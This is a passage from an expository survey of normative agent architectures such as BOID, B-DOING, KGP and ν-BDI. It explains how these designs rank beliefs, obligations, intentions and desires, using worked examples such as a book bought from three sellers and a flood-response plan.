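Other designs give beliefs the same precedence over intentions. *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (2014) describes a logic-based agent that drops an intended action once it believes the action has become impossible and makes a new plan if it has time.

When beliefs come first, even a mistaken belief can keep an obligation from becoming a goal. In the original example of a conflict between a belief and an obligation, the speaker ought to see his mother-in-law but *thinks* he has no time. This is a much weaker obstacle than a broken car, yet BOID treats the two alike. If the agent believes it will not make the visit, the duty never becomes a goal. A programmer who writes careless belief rules about being too busy therefore weakens every obligation without changing the priority order.

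### Realistic, stable, social and selfish agents

Dastani and van der Torre define the types as follows, writing each order as a string of initials. BOID is both one of these orders and the name of the architecture, so hyphens help distinguish the two.

- **Realistic**: beliefs rank above obligations, intentions and desires. All six remaining orders qualify.
- **Stable**: realistic, with intentions above desires. The orders are B-I-O-D, B-I-D-O and B-O-I-D.
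- **Social**: realistic, with obligations above desires. The orders are B-O-I-D, B-O-D-I and B-I-O-D.
- **Selfish**: realistic, with desires above obligations. The orders are B-D-I-O, B-D-O-I and B-I-D-O.

"Above" means that ρ gives every rule of one component a higher number than every rule of the other. The paper's prose twice describes selfish agents as putting desires before *intentions*, but its formula and list of orders both compare desires with obligations.

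The two papers define "stable" differently. In the 2001 paper, a stable or "simple-minded" agent ranks intentions above both desires and obligations, which only B-I-O-D and B-I-D-O do. By the 2002 definition, B-O-I-D is stable too, although its obligations override its intentions. The 2001 paper also calls agents super-social if obligations come directly after beliefs, and super-selfish if desires do.

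### Partial orders and the lattice

An agent type need not rank every component against every other. Dastani and van der Torre illustrate this with a man who ought to settle a debt, desires a holiday and intends to go to a conference, but can afford only one. The first time, he pays the debt. He then falls into debt again by buying too many expensive books, and this time he chooses the conference. When the conference is cancelled and his mother offers to pay his debt, he goes on holiday. His conduct fits a type that ranks desires last and does not rank obligations against intentions. His friend, in the same position, chooses the holiday, but the travel agencies have sold out, so he goes to the conference instead.

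The paper arranges the realistic types in a lattice, a diagram in which types with more constraints stand higher. The most general type, "realistic", is at the bottom. Above it are the six types that add one comparison, including stable, social and selfish. The next six types either put one component above the other two, as in "obligations before intentions and desires", or put one below the other two, as with the man in debt. Above these are the six complete orders, for a total of nineteen realistic types. The top of the lattice is a contradiction, which no priority function can satisfy.

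Combining two types means moving up the lattice to the first point that satisfies both. An agent that is both social and stable ranks its desires last, so its order is either B-O-I-D or B-I-O-D. An agent that is both selfish and stable ranks intentions above desires and desires above obligations, so its order must be B-I-D-O. No agent can be both social and selfish.

Dastani and van der Torre count 24 complete orders of the four components when beliefs need not come first, and 144 partial ones. The second figure is too low, because four distinct items allow 219 partial orders, including the 24 complete ones.

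A designer can implement a partial type by giving the unranked components equal numbers. The man in debt would then have one extension in which he pays and one in which he attends the conference, and I⁺ would have to select one. Broersen and colleagues likewise say that a super-selfish agent's type cannot resolve a conflict between its plan to attend a conference and its duty to visit its mother-in-law, so the agent must decide in some other way.

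### One afternoon under six orders

Broersen and colleagues use the example of someone who intends to go to the cinema but ought to visit their mother. Adding a desire to go swimming, and the belief that there is time for only one of the three, gives a case that separates all six complete orders. The rules are:

- Intention: ⊤ ↪ cinema
- Obligation: ⊤ ↪ mother
- Desire: ⊤ ↪ swim
- Beliefs: six rules, each running from one activity to the negation of another, such as cinema ↪ ¬mother

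A B-O-I-D agent starts with no applicable belief rules, so it applies its obligation and adds *mother*. The belief rules then add ¬cinema and ¬swim, which block the intention and the desire. Each of the other agents likewise acts on the component that comes right after its beliefs.

Suppose this first choice is impossible because the cinema is closed, the mother is away or the pool is shut. The agent observes this before it starts, so W already contains the negation of that choice, and the first motive never becomes applicable. The next component then determines the choice.

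| Order | Type | First choice | If that is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-I-O-D | stable, social | cinema | visit mother |
| B-I-D-O | stable, selfish | cinema | swim |
| B-O-I-D | stable, social | visit mother | cinema |
| B-O-D-I | social | visit mother | swim |
| B-D-I-O | selfish | swim | cinema |
| B-D-O-I | selfish | swim | visit mother |

The first choice divides the six agents into three pairs, and the second choice separates the members of each pair. The labels "social" and "selfish" are less reliable guides to behavior than they seem. One social agent and one selfish agent both go to the cinema, and their behavior would differ only if the cinema closed. The selfish B-D-O-I agent visits its mother when the pool is closed, whereas the social B-I-O-D agent does not visit its mother as long as the cinema is open.

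The second place has this effect only if the agent knows about the obstacle when it calculates its goals. If it learns only during planning that the film is sold out, it has no second extension to use instead, so it would have to record the failure as a belief and calculate again. Dastani and van der Torre leave the choice of a replacement to later work, saying that it should depend on the agent's type. Jan Broersen returned to the problem in a 2020 talk, *How to make the BOID ethical (and other observations)*. He asked why an agent should reason about a proposition if it has no plan for making it true, and suggested giving each proposition a "control level", which would need a new semantics.

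### Does a social agent keep its obligations?

The B-I-O-D agent is social, but it keeps its plan to go to the cinema when it ought to visit its mother. Broersen and colleagues accept that a social agent will violate its obligation if it isn't open-minded enough to reconsider its plan.

This makes compliance depend on when an obligation arises. Suppose that on Monday the agent only desires to see a film. Nothing conflicts with the desire, so *cinema* enters the extension and returns in the next round as a prior intention. On Tuesday the agent's mother falls ill, and it acquires a duty to visit her. Because seeing the film is now an intention, it overrides the duty. If the duty had also arisen on Monday, it would have defeated the desire, and the agent would have visited her. A B-O-I-D agent visits her in either case, although it is also stable by the 2002 definition.

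The difference is relevant to how *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, by Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), classifies BOID. They place it among the architectures that regiment norms, preventing violations instead of attaching consequences to them. They argue that although BOID has no explicit enforcement mechanism, socially responsible agents regiment norms because they always choose actions that fulfil their obligations.

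For B-I-O-D, the cinema case refutes the claim. The claim is more plausible for B-O-I-D and B-O-D-I, where obligations come directly after beliefs, but it still depends on several conditions. The obligations must be compatible, since no ranking lets an agent be both honest and polite when the two conflict. The agent must not believe that it will fail to comply, and its planner must find a plan that works.

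The order of calculation also matters, because a ranking only decides between rules that are applicable at the same time. An obligation that becomes applicable later can lose to a lower-ranked attitude. Suppose a B-O-I-D agent intends to keep its Saturdays free and desires to join a gardening club, whose members ought to work on the club's Saturday stall. At first, no obligation is applicable, because the agent isn't a member. The intention adds a free Saturday, from which a belief rule derives that the agent will not work on the stall. The desire then adds membership, which satisfies the obligation's condition, but the extension already contains the negation of its conclusion. The agent therefore joins the club and violates its rule, even though obligations outrank both intentions and desires. A B-O-D-I agent would work on the stall, because it joins the club before considering its intention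 to keep Saturdays free.

Broersen gives a case in which an intention becomes applicable too late to block a conflicting obligation. An agent intends to go to a party. If it goes, it desires to drive and ought to drink with its friends. If it drives, it intends not to drink. Under B-I-O-D, the calculation adds the party, then drinking, then driving. The intention not to drink becomes applicable only after drinking is in the extension, so the agent's goals include both drinking and driving. Broersen leaves open whether this is an error, and suggests that it may happen because BOID cannot reason from drinking back to not driving.

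Even an agent that meets all the conditions complies only because of the numbers in its priority function, ρ. Yan and colleagues recognise self-enforcement, in which agents enforce norms on themselves, and a social agent could count as regimenting itself in that sense. But it still has contrary motives, and a change to ρ is enough to make it act on them. NoA, a normative agent architecture described by Kollingbaum in 2005, is a clearer case of regimentation. According to *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017), NoA agents always comply because they have no goals or values of their own that could conflict with a norm.

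### Trivial obligations and weighty desires

Ranking whole components ignores how much each motive matters. Suppose an agent ought to return a library book today, and the fine for a day's delay is a few cents. Its sister is in town for one hour, and it badly wants to see her. A social agent that can't do both and has no relevant intentions returns the book. It puts even its least important obligation ahead of its strongest desire, and adding more desires doesn't change the result. A selfish agent has the opposite problem, since its desire for a nap defeats its duty to collect a child from school.

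Dastani and van der Torre acknowledge that in many practical applications an agent prefers some of its obligations to some of its desires, and other desires to other obligations. They propose splitting each component into subcomponents and ranking those. In the library book example, the designer could give weighty obligations the number 4, weighty desires 3, trivial obligations 2 and trivial desires 1. With this ranking, the agent sees its sister, and it also collects the child instead of taking the nap.

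This repair removes much of the simplicity of agent types. The agent is no longer social or selfish, because each definition requires every rule of one component to outrank every rule of the other. Splitting obligations, intentions and desires into two parts each also raises the number of complete orders with beliefs first from 6 to 720, or to 90 if weighty motives must precede trivial ones of the same kind.

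Priorities on individual rules can settle conflicts that an agent type cannot. Dastani and van der Torre give the example of an agent that intends to smoke, intends not to smoke in non-smoking areas, and believes that it is in one. If the two intentions have equal priority, the calculation yields one extension in which the agent smokes and one in which it doesn't. If the intention about non-smoking areas has higher priority, only the second extension remains.

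However finely the designer ranks the rules, their numbers are fixed in advance, while the importance of a duty depends on circumstances. If another reader has reserved the library book, returning it matters more, and the programmer has to anticipate this by adding a rule, such as reserved ↪ returned, with a higher number. The calculation also compares rules one at a time. Suppose that returning the book would make the agent miss a concert and a dinner as well as the meeting with its sister, and that each of these three desires ranks just below the obligation. The agent still returns the book, because adding the desires together would require a measure of preference or utility, and the agent has only an order.

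### Where the ranking gets its authority

In a talk at a Luxembourg meeting on the next decade of deontic logic, Broersen raised objections that finer priorities do not answer. One concerns Chisholm's paradox, a standard puzzle about duties that depend on whether someone has fulfilled another duty. An agent ought to help its neighbours. If it helps, it ought to tell them that it is coming, and if it does not help, it ought not to tell them. The agent intends not to help. If intentions and obligations have equal priority, BOID's definitions give two extensions, {help, tell} and {¬help, ¬tell}.

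Broersen accepts only {¬help, ¬tell} as correct. The other extension is {help, tell}, which his slides print as {¬help, tell}. The rules cannot produce the printed version, because the duty to tell applies only once helping is in the extension. The extension {help, tell} could describe an agent that gives up its intention and does its duty, so it is wrong only if the intention counts as settled. Ranking intentions above obligations treats the intention as settled and leaves only the extension Broersen accepts. He adds that ordering the obligations among themselves would not resolve the conflict, since the initial tie is between an obligation and an intention.

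Two examples suggest that attitudes differ in more than rank. Suppose one group of economists predicts inflation, another predicts deflation, and either would probably cause a downturn. BOID produces two extensions, and both contain the downturn. Broersen doubts that the agent should believe there will be a downturn, because each group's prediction undermines the other's. Now suppose a student wants to study in Amsterdam and also in Utrecht, cannot do both, and would struggle to find housing in either city. The two extensions again share a conclusion, that housing will be hard to find, but here it seems justified, because wanting to go to Utrecht casts no doubt on wanting to go to Amsterdam. The rules have the same form in both cases, so no assignment of numbers to them would explain why beliefs and desires should behave differently.

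Broersen also asks where the agent's morality would come from. In BOID it comes from the obligation rules, which the programmer writes. He does not accept a rule such as "you need to help your neighbour" as a true moral source, because the programmer would have to supply one for every situation. An agent could learn its rules from examples, but he thinks this would lead to moral relativism. He asks whether the source could instead be an extra component containing general principles such as fairness, proportionality and tolerance. The slides do not explain how this component would produce or rank obligations, so the programmer might still have to supply the numbers that rank them. He also raises the possibility that logic of this kind can only produce agents for legal contexts, not ethical ones.

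### Obligations as checks in defeasible logic

Some researchers brought agent types into defeasible logic, in which a rule's conclusion stands unless an opposing rule applies and no stronger rule defeats that opposing rule. *Preferences of Agents in Defeasible Logic* (Dastani, Governatori and colleagues, 2005) extends the logic to languages for programming agents with preferences and planned actions, and discusses patterns of agent types. *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2015) uses defeasible logic for a different account of where goals come from.

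In this account, an agent's motives start as ranked lists of acceptable outcomes. Alice's list for Saturday is to visit John, or failing that her parents, or failing that to watch a film at home. The logic writes this as a single outcome rule:

saturday ⇒ visit_John ⊙ visit_parents ⊙ watch_film

The symbol ⊙ means "or, if that is not possible". The same list gives Alice several attitudes:

- Her **desires** are all the outcomes on the list, except any whose opposite a stronger rule supports.
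- Her **goal** is the outcome she prefers most.
- Her **intention** is the first outcome that her beliefs do not rule out.
- Her **social intention** is the first outcome that neither her beliefs nor her obligations rule out.

If John is away, Alice still has the goal of visiting him but intends to visit her parents. If John is at home serving a sentence that forbids visitors, she has the intention to visit him and the social intention to visit her parents. The logic derives both intentions, and the agent or its designer decides whether to comply.

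The obligation changed Alice's social intention only by moving her further down a list she already had. Governatori and colleagues say that norms filter social intentions. Their definitions allow belief rules to produce conclusions about goals and intentions. For example, Alice usually brings chocolates when she visits John, so her desire to visit him gives her the desire to bring them. Obligation rules, however, can produce only obligations.

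An example with a positive duty shows the effect of this restriction. Suppose Alice ought to visit her aunt in hospital, but the visit is not on her list and she believes it would leave no time for anything else. The logic derives the obligation, but no desire, goal or intention to visit her aunt. It also turns Alice's beliefs about the time into obligations not to visit John, not to visit her parents and not to watch a film. These obligations block every social intention she might have had. If Alice acts on her ordinary intention, she visits John. If she acts only on social intentions, she does nothing. Either way she does not visit her aunt, just as the shopping agent with a strict action filter did nothing and left its bill unpaid.

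A social agent in BOID adds the content of an obligation to its goals ahead of its desires, whereas Governatori and colleagues use "social" for an agent that does not knowingly commit itself to anything forbidden.

Their approach does have a computational advantage. They prove that the time to compute all the attitudes grows only linearly with the size of the theory, whereas each tie in BOID can double the number of extensions. Defeasible logic avoids this growth by not building alternatives. If two obligation rules require opposite things and neither is stronger, the logic derives neither obligation. BOID would give one extension for each obligation, and each extension would show which duty the agent had violated.

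Duties can generate goals in the logic, because a rule's conditions may be obligations. A programmer could write an outcome rule that makes visiting her aunt an acceptable outcome for Alice if she ought to visit. Alice would then form the social intention to go. But the programmer would have to add such a rule for every positive duty, which BOID's obligation rules make unnecessary.

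## Weighing obligations against desires without a fixed ranking

A fixed ranking of attitudes treats a trivial obligation and a weighty one alike. In 2002, Dignum and colleagues proposed a more flexible architecture, B-DOING, named after beliefs, desires, obligations, intentions, norms and goals. Desires, obligations and norms each give the agent a ranking of possible situations from better to worse. A process called goal maintenance combines these rankings to select goals.

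In a second process, intention maintenance, the agent decides which goals to commit to and how to achieve them. Existing goals also affect the first process, because an agent strongly committed to what it is doing switches only for a much better alternative. The agent may also drop a goal that no longer serves a purpose, as when someone trying to earn money wins the lottery.

### How each motive orders situations

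The order based on desires follows one general rule, that a situation ranks above another if it satisfies every desire the other satisfies and at least one more. The rule leaves open how to rank two situations when each satisfies a desire the other doesn't. Because desires can conflict, there may be no best situation.

In the logic of Dignum, Morley and colleagues, obligations order situations by punishment. PW(w, a, b, x) is the cost to agent a, in situation w, of the penalty enforced by society x if a fails in its obligation to b. Norms order situations by SW(w, x), the social worth of w to society x.

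Dignum and colleagues illustrate social worth with a school working bee, a day when volunteers do jobs for the school. Taking part uses some of each volunteer's time, but the other members benefit from the work, and the school community becomes closer than gifts of money would make it. A norm of taking part amounts to a claim that these benefits outweigh the time each volunteer gives up.

Norms and obligations can reinforce each other. If a society has a norm of keeping one's obligations, an agent has two reasons to repay a debt, the penalty for not paying and the norm itself.

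PW has separate values for each creditor, so an agent that owes three sellers has three orderings based on obligations. But the method for combining motives starts from a single ordering for obligations, so the designer must merge the three first.

### One book, three sellers

The shopping agent has a $50 budget and makes three commitments to buy the same book. It first bids $35 on eBay, then promises the broker El Cheapo to buy a copy if the broker finds one for under $30. When its owner says the book must arrive by Monday, the agent orders it from Amazon for $40. Then its eBay bid wins, and El Cheapo finds a copy for $28. Cancelling the Amazon order costs $10, though Amazon may waive the fee for a regular customer.

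| Seller paid | Price | Total, with any cancellation fee | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $40 | $40 | Damaged public reputation on eBay, some trouble with El Cheapo |
| eBay | $35 | $45 | Some trouble with El Cheapo |
| El Cheapo | $28 | $38 | Damaged public reputation on eBay |

The agent wants to pay as little as possible, so its desires put El Cheapo first. Its norms are to honour all commitments where possible and to put public ones first in a conflict, because losing public reputation does the most social harm, so they put eBay first. Dignum and colleagues judge that paying Amazon would bring the lightest penalties, so the obligations put Amazon first. That judgement holds only if the agent considers both the damage on eBay and the trouble with El Cheapo to be individually less serious than a $10 fee.

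### Arrow's theorem inside one agent

Social choice theory studies how to combine several rankings into one, usually the rankings of different people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) illustrates the difficulty with three people who rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces a cycle. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, every method of combining rankings violates at least one of a few reasonable conditions.

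Doyle and Wellman (1991), in *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories*, applied the theorem to a single reasoner. In place of voters they had criteria for preferring one conclusion to another, such as how specific the evidence is or how reliable the statistics are. Dignum and colleagues took over their five conditions for motives:

- **Collective rationality:** the combined order is a function of the separate orders, whatever those happen to be.
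- **Pareto principle:** if one order places A above B and none places B above A, the combined order places A above B.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the combined ranking of A and B depends only on how the separate orders rank those two.
- **Nondictatorship:** no single order always determines the combined one.
- **Conflict resolution:** if any separate order compares A and B, the combined order does too.

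A method can satisfy all five conditions when there are only two options, but not when there are three, as in the book case. Doyle and Wellman also found that the problem remains if every order comes from a default rule, the kind of rule that BOID adapted from Reiter, because six default rules can together produce every strict ranking of three alternatives.

Arrow's theorem concerns rankings that carry no information about how strong each preference is. Arrow left strength out because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This objection is weaker for a single agent that pays both the price of a book and a cancellation fee from the same budget. It keeps some force when norms are valued by their benefit to a society rather than to the agent.

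### Letting one motive rule

The simplest way to avoid the theorem is to give up nondictatorship. Dignum and colleagues call an agent dutiful if its obligations always prevail, social if its norms do, and hedonistic if its desires do. (In BOID, "social" means that obligations outrank desires.) BOID's six orders likewise fix in advance which attitude prevails. Doyle and Wellman conclude that designers can't expect to do much better than rigid priorities of this kind. They accept a single ruling criterion where the designer fully understands the problem, but think such understanding is unlikely when each criterion covers only part of what matters.

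In the book case, the dutiful agent pays Amazon, the social agent pays eBay and the hedonistic agent pays El Cheapo. The dutiful agent chooses poorly. Paying El Cheapo would cost $2 less, even with Amazon's $10 fee, and would avoid trouble with the broker while doing the same damage on eBay. An agent that ranks situations only by penalties misses this because it counts the fee but not the $12 price difference.

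### A common scale

A second option is to put all motives on one scale of utility, so that a strong enough desire can outweigh a minor obligation. Let r be the dollar value that the agent gives to its reputation on eBay, and h the value of avoiding trouble with El Cheapo. The total costs are then:

- Amazon: 40 + r + h
- eBay: 45 + h
- El Cheapo: 38 + r

Amazon always costs more than El Cheapo, so the agent never pays Amazon. It pays eBay if r exceeds h by more than $7, and El Cheapo if the difference is smaller. For example, with r at $9 and h at $1, paying eBay costs $46, El Cheapo $47 and Amazon $50.

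Dignum and colleagues object that such weights are static, whereas $10 matters less to someone with a higher income, and an obligation matters more if it is owed to someone the agent knows and trusts. But a utility function can take income and trust into account, just as their own preference orders depend on the agent's present state. It is harder to choose r and h, and to decide how much the benefit to society should count for the agent. The later ν-BDI architecture also uses utilities, but to choose between plans. A common scale may also remove a duty's natural limit if the agent can always gain more utility by doing more.

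### Two out of three

Dignum and colleagues also suggest simple rules that need no scale. If no norms or obligations apply, or they agree with the agent's desires, the agent follows its desires. Otherwise, it chooses the alternative that at least two of the three sources put first. They admit that these rules are oversimplified, and defend each possible majority separately:

- If desires and obligations agree against norms, the agent chose to take on the obligations, so it apparently values them more.
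- If desires and norms agree against obligations, breaking the obligation mainly affects the one party to whom the agent owes it.
- If norms and obligations agree against desires, the agent should comply, because sanctions could interfere with its later goals.

The second defence does little for the creditor, the person the obligation protects. In ordinary cases, though, the norm of paying debts protects creditors. Suppose the agent owes a single seller $35 and would rather spend the money on something else. The obligation and the norm both favour paying, so they outnumber the desire. For an isolated debt, the majority rule therefore gives the same result as ranking obligations above desires.

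In the book case, each source ranks a different seller first, so there is no majority. Dignum and colleagues say at one point that desires and norms together would lead the agent to pay eBay, but eBay is the most expensive choice while the fee applies. They acknowledge that the rule does not work on their example.

Comparing the sellers two at a time does not reliably help. Suppose the penalties rank Amazon first, eBay second and El Cheapo third. By total cost, the desires rank El Cheapo first, Amazon second and eBay third. The norms put eBay first, but the example leaves open how they rank the other two. Amazon then beats eBay, and eBay beats El Cheapo, each by two sources to one. If the norms rank the promise to El Cheapo above an order that Amazon lets customers cancel for a fee, El Cheapo beats Amazon and the result is a cycle.

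The rule works if Amazon waives its fee, because failing to pay Amazon then carries no penalty. eBay therefore ranks first under both obligations and norms, and the agent pays $35. If the fee stands, Dignum and colleagues suggest falling back on a fixed order of obligations, norms and desires. The agent then pays Amazon, the option that the cost comparison ruled out.

### Comparing what would follow

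Dignum and colleagues' last suggestion is for the agent to work out the situation that each choice would produce. Paying El Cheapo leads to a fine from Amazon, a bad reputation on eBay and the lowest cost. The agent compares the "scores" of the three situations. This corrects the dutiful agent's mistake, because the price and the penalties appear in the same description. But they do not explain how to calculate the scores, and any calculation would need something like the common scale.

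In their story, the agent first persuades Amazon to waive the fee. It then offers to pay eBay and discovers that the seller misdescribed the book, so it can cancel the bid. It buys from El Cheapo and satisfies all its norms, obligations and desires. The agent reached this result by negotiating to change its alternatives, without needing scores or a rule for combining motives. A method that ranks a given set of alternatives leaves out such negotiation.

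### Priorities that depend on circumstances

A designer can also keep priorities but make them conditional, so that one goal outranks another only in certain circumstances. *Normative KGP Agents*, by Sadri, Stathis and Toni, does this for the KGP (knowledge, goals and plan) agent. The agent has personal goals, reactive goals that respond to changes in its surroundings, and social goals that come from the obligations attached to its roles.

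Their example concerns John, who has £600 and plans to upgrade his computer by buying a new PC for £500. He then learns that he has a parking fine of £150. The agent handles the conflict as follows:

1. A rule for car owners turns the news of the fine into a social action, paying £150 by a set time.
2. Another rule marks two actions as incompatible if their combined cost exceeds the agent's balance. Here they cost £650.
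3. A socially responsible agent gives social actions priority over personal ones, so it deletes the plan to buy the PC.
4. The agent plans again for the goal of upgrading the computer, and may decide to buy a cheaper hard disk.

The obligation removes one way of achieving John's goal without removing the goal. If the designer reverses the priority, the agent is selfish and meets its obligations only when they don't interfere with its own goals. An irresponsible agent has no social rules and never derives an obligation.

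In another example, John wants to extend his house, which requires him to inform the local authority, and to plant a large tree, which would illegally block his neighbour's view. Sadri and colleagues describe a middle course in which he informs the authority but plants the tree anyway. Their selfish agent would do this, since only the norm against blocking the view obstructs a personal goal. With conditional priorities, a designer could make finer distinctions, such as letting an obligation override a personal plan only when the obligation's deadline is close or its sanction exceeds a certain amount. Sadri and colleagues say that adding utilities, rewards and sanctions to the rules would be straightforward, but they do not develop this.

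The priorities between social and personal goals do not solve the book case, because all three payments are social actions. The agent would correctly find that it cannot afford more than one, but it would need a further rule to choose between them, such as one putting public commitments first.

The example rule for affordability also has a gap, because it compares actions two at a time. An agent with £600 and three £250 bills can afford any two of them, so the rule detects no conflict, even though the bills total £750.

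Contradictory norms cause a more serious problem. If an agent is obliged to do something and prohibited from doing it at the same time, the procedure that derives social goals finds no consistent answer. The agent then keeps its old list of social goals, so even unrelated new obligations are not added. Sadri and colleagues leave implementation to future work, so there is no experimental evidence of how often this would happen.

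### Obligations as other people's preferences

*Preferences, Paths, Power, Goals and Norms*, by Oren, van Riemsdijk and Vasconcelos, represents both obligations and goals as preferences over possible courses of events. In this model, an obligation expresses what the creditor wants, and the agent bound by it may not care about complying.

The creditor prefers courses of events with fewer violations. An agent prefers to achieve each of its goals more often, but only when comparing courses in which the goal arises equally often. Without that restriction, as Oren and colleagues point out, an agent that wants to avoid broken fingers would seek out situations in which someone might break them, so that it could escape unharmed more often. Their rules also avoid the problem in Al's case, because they count violations rather than fulfilled obligations.

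In their main example, a student wants to borrow a library book, keep it until week 3 and avoid a fine, but the library requires the book back by week 2. Returning it late and paying a fine satisfies the wish to keep it, while returning it on time satisfies the wish to avoid a fine, so the model ranks each outcome above the other. The agent breaks such cycles with meta-preferences (preferences about preferences), which delete one of the two rankings. Oren and colleagues call this method crude because it settles conflicts between particular outcomes rather than between the goals and norms behind them. In effect, the designer enters priorities by hand, one pair of outcomes at a time.

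The obligation belongs to the creditor's preferences, so it influences the student only through a possible fine. In a variant of the example where the library can't impose fines itself, returning the book on time and failing to do so are both stable outcomes, even if the student cares most about avoiding a fine. The library can rule out the second by obliging a finance agent to fine late borrowers. A positive duty that no one enforces would therefore give the agent no motive to act. Oren and colleagues don't model agents that comply out of concern for the creditor, leaving them to later work.

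### Resolving conflicts between norms in advance

When norms conflict, a designer can decide which to keep before the agent starts work. Joyce (2020) presents a method for this in a master's dissertation, *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, but does not cover desires. Joyce draws each norm as a point and joins conflicting norms with lines. An algorithm then colours the points so that no two joined points share a colour. Norms of the same colour are therefore compatible, and the agent adopts the norms of the colour with the highest score.

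The score depends on a policy that the designer chooses. One policy favours newer norms, another favours norms from a higher authority, and a third favours more specific norms. Each colour gets a point whenever one of its norms outranks a conflicting norm. The printed formula for the policy favouring newer norms gives points to the *older* norm, so it needs reversing.

In the book case, the three debts all conflict with one another, so each gets its own colour and the choice depends only on the policy. If the policy is to favour the newest obligation, the agent pays El Cheapo. If it is to favour the highest authority, the agent pays Amazon, the only seller whose claim the law enforces. Colouring the graph doesn't help here, but it is more useful when only some of the norms in a large set conflict.

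Joyce proves that the chosen norms are always admissible in the sense used in argumentation theory. A set of norms, treated as arguments, is admissible if its members do not attack each other and together they attack every norm that attacks any of them. Joyce assumes that all conflicts are mutual, so each norm attacks its attackers. The proof therefore guarantees only that the chosen norms are compatible, which was already true of any set of norms with the same colour.

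Joyce tested the method on 16 artificial norms with between 1 and 240 randomly chosen conflicts, running ten trials at each level. The method kept more norms than dropping conflicting norms at random. When Joyce chose the largest colour, it kept about as many as a search for the largest compatible set. It kept fewer than a search for a largest admissible set, but that comparison cannot be like for like, because every admissible set is compatible and so cannot be larger than the largest compatible set. Joyce made the comparison by laying the new graphs over a published graph from an earlier study.

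A second version adds any leftover norms that fit with the chosen colour. This kept more norms when Joyce scored colours by importance, but it did not raise the total importance score in a further test with 250 trials per level.

Joyce also proposes keeping a weaker norm for the times when the stronger one does not apply or the agent cannot follow it. A worker who must focus on work from nine to five and take lunch from twelve to one would then work before and after lunch. The shopping agent would keep an obligation that lost to another in reserve. If eBay came first and the seller turned out to have misdescribed the book, the agent would move on to the next seller. Joyce argues that this version improves on the others but did not test it, because counting the norms kept no longer measures success when the agent keeps every norm in some form.

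## How an obligation changes the choice of plan

Deciding which seller to pay leaves open how the agent pays and whether another way of getting the book would have been better. A typical BDI agent acts only by running plans from its library, so an obligation can affect what it does only through those plans. Designers have tried using obligations to give the agent a new plan, to change how it ranks the plans it already has, and to add a step to a plan it has chosen.

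### Adding plans for obligations, removing them for prohibitions

In 2009, Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck extended AgentSpeak(L), a language for programming BDI agents, so that an agent could change its own plan library in response to norms. Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues describe how this works in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (2015). The agent learns of a norm through its ordinary perceptions. When an obligation comes into force, the agent adds a plan to fulfill it. When a prohibition comes into force, the agent suppresses the plans that would violate it. For example, a shopping agent could gain a plan for paying a seller and lose its bidding plans while bidding was banned. It would need the added plan because suppressing plans, like any other way of filtering actions, could not make it pay.

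Accounts differ on whether these agents can break a norm. Meneguzzi and colleagues say that an agent can ignore a norm it has perceived. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* (2026), say that an agent cannot decide to violate one. Both claims can be true if the agent chooses only once, when it perceives the norm. It can ignore the norm then, but once it accepts a prohibition, the forbidden plans are no longer in its library, so it cannot compare them with the permitted ones when a goal comes up.

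Each of the 2009 norms also refers either to a very specific instance of a plan or to all its instances, so a ban on driving through flooded areas would have to name every flooded area separately or disable driving altogether.

NoA, whose agents always comply, also treats prohibitions and obligations differently. According to Yan and colleagues, it handles prohibitions by filtering out actions that violate the norms the agent has adopted. It goes further with obligations than the 2009 system does, because it replaces the agent's goals with the fulfilment of specific norms, according to *Nu-BDI* (2012) by Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues. A NoA agent that owes $35 pays because paying has become its goal, but on this description it has nothing to do when no obligation is in force. In a later extension of NoA, agents label forbidden actions instead of excluding them, and then decide whether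 to perform them.

### Restricting a plan instead of removing it

Meneguzzi, Luck and colleagues later designed ν-BDI to interfere less with the agent's choices. A norm in ν-BDI has an identifier, a requirement, a condition that activates the norm and a condition that ends it. The requirement obliges or forbids either an action or a state. Both are necessary because a law may forbid one way of reaching a state without forbidding the state itself. In their example, no law forbids being under the influence of opiates, but taking heroin is illegal and taking prescribed morphine is not.

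A requirement can also include a numerical constraint, so that one norm covers many cases. The agent stores the general norm and creates a specific copy whenever the activation condition becomes true for a particular place or person.

The 2012 version uses these constraints to adjust plans. Its example is an agent that helps emergency services during a flood. The agent has a plan that isolates a flooded area, evacuates its people to a second area and reroutes traffic through a third. One norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area. Another obliges the agent to reroute traffic through an area numbered one to three above the flooded one. If area 2 is flooded and areas 3 and 6 are unsafe, the agent annotates the plan as follows:

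- isolate area 2: no constraint
- evacuate area 2 to area Y: Y is neither 3 nor 6
- reroute traffic from area 2 through area Z: Z is between 3 and 5

The agent negates a prohibition's constraint and copies an obligation's constraint unchanged. It can then run the plan with any values of Y and Z that satisfy every annotation. The plan stays in the library, and the agent loses only some ways of carrying it out.

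This treatment suits prohibitions better than obligations, because the agent annotates only the steps that a norm covers. Another plan for the same event might isolate and evacuate the area but never reroute traffic. The obligation adds no constraint to this plan, so the plan counts as compliant even though it leaves the obligation unfulfilled. Meneguzzi and colleagues acknowledge that picking the first compliant plan ignores others that might also achieve obligations. They add a ranking of plans by utility, which compliance raises and violation lowers. The agent can then break a norm if the reward is large enough or if it cannot otherwise achieve its goal.

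### Simulating plans in ν-BDI

The 2015 version of ν-BDI ranks plans by simulating them. The agent applies each action of a plan to a copy of its beliefs and updates the norms in force after every step. It then counts the norms that the plan has fulfilled and violated, and calculates:

utility = base utility + (f × f_w) − (v × v_w)

Here f and v are the numbers of fulfilments and violations, and f_w and v_w are their weights. The base utility is the value of achieving the plan's goal. The agent adopts the plan with the highest total.

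In the example, area 1 is flooded, and the agent must isolate it, evacuate its people to another area and deploy emergency services from a third. The plan also requires the third area to have a higher number than the second. One norm forbids evacuation to an unsafe area, and another obliges the agent to deploy the services from area 2, 3 or 4. Isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe until the services arrive. With a base utility of 0 and both weights set to 1, the six options score as follows:

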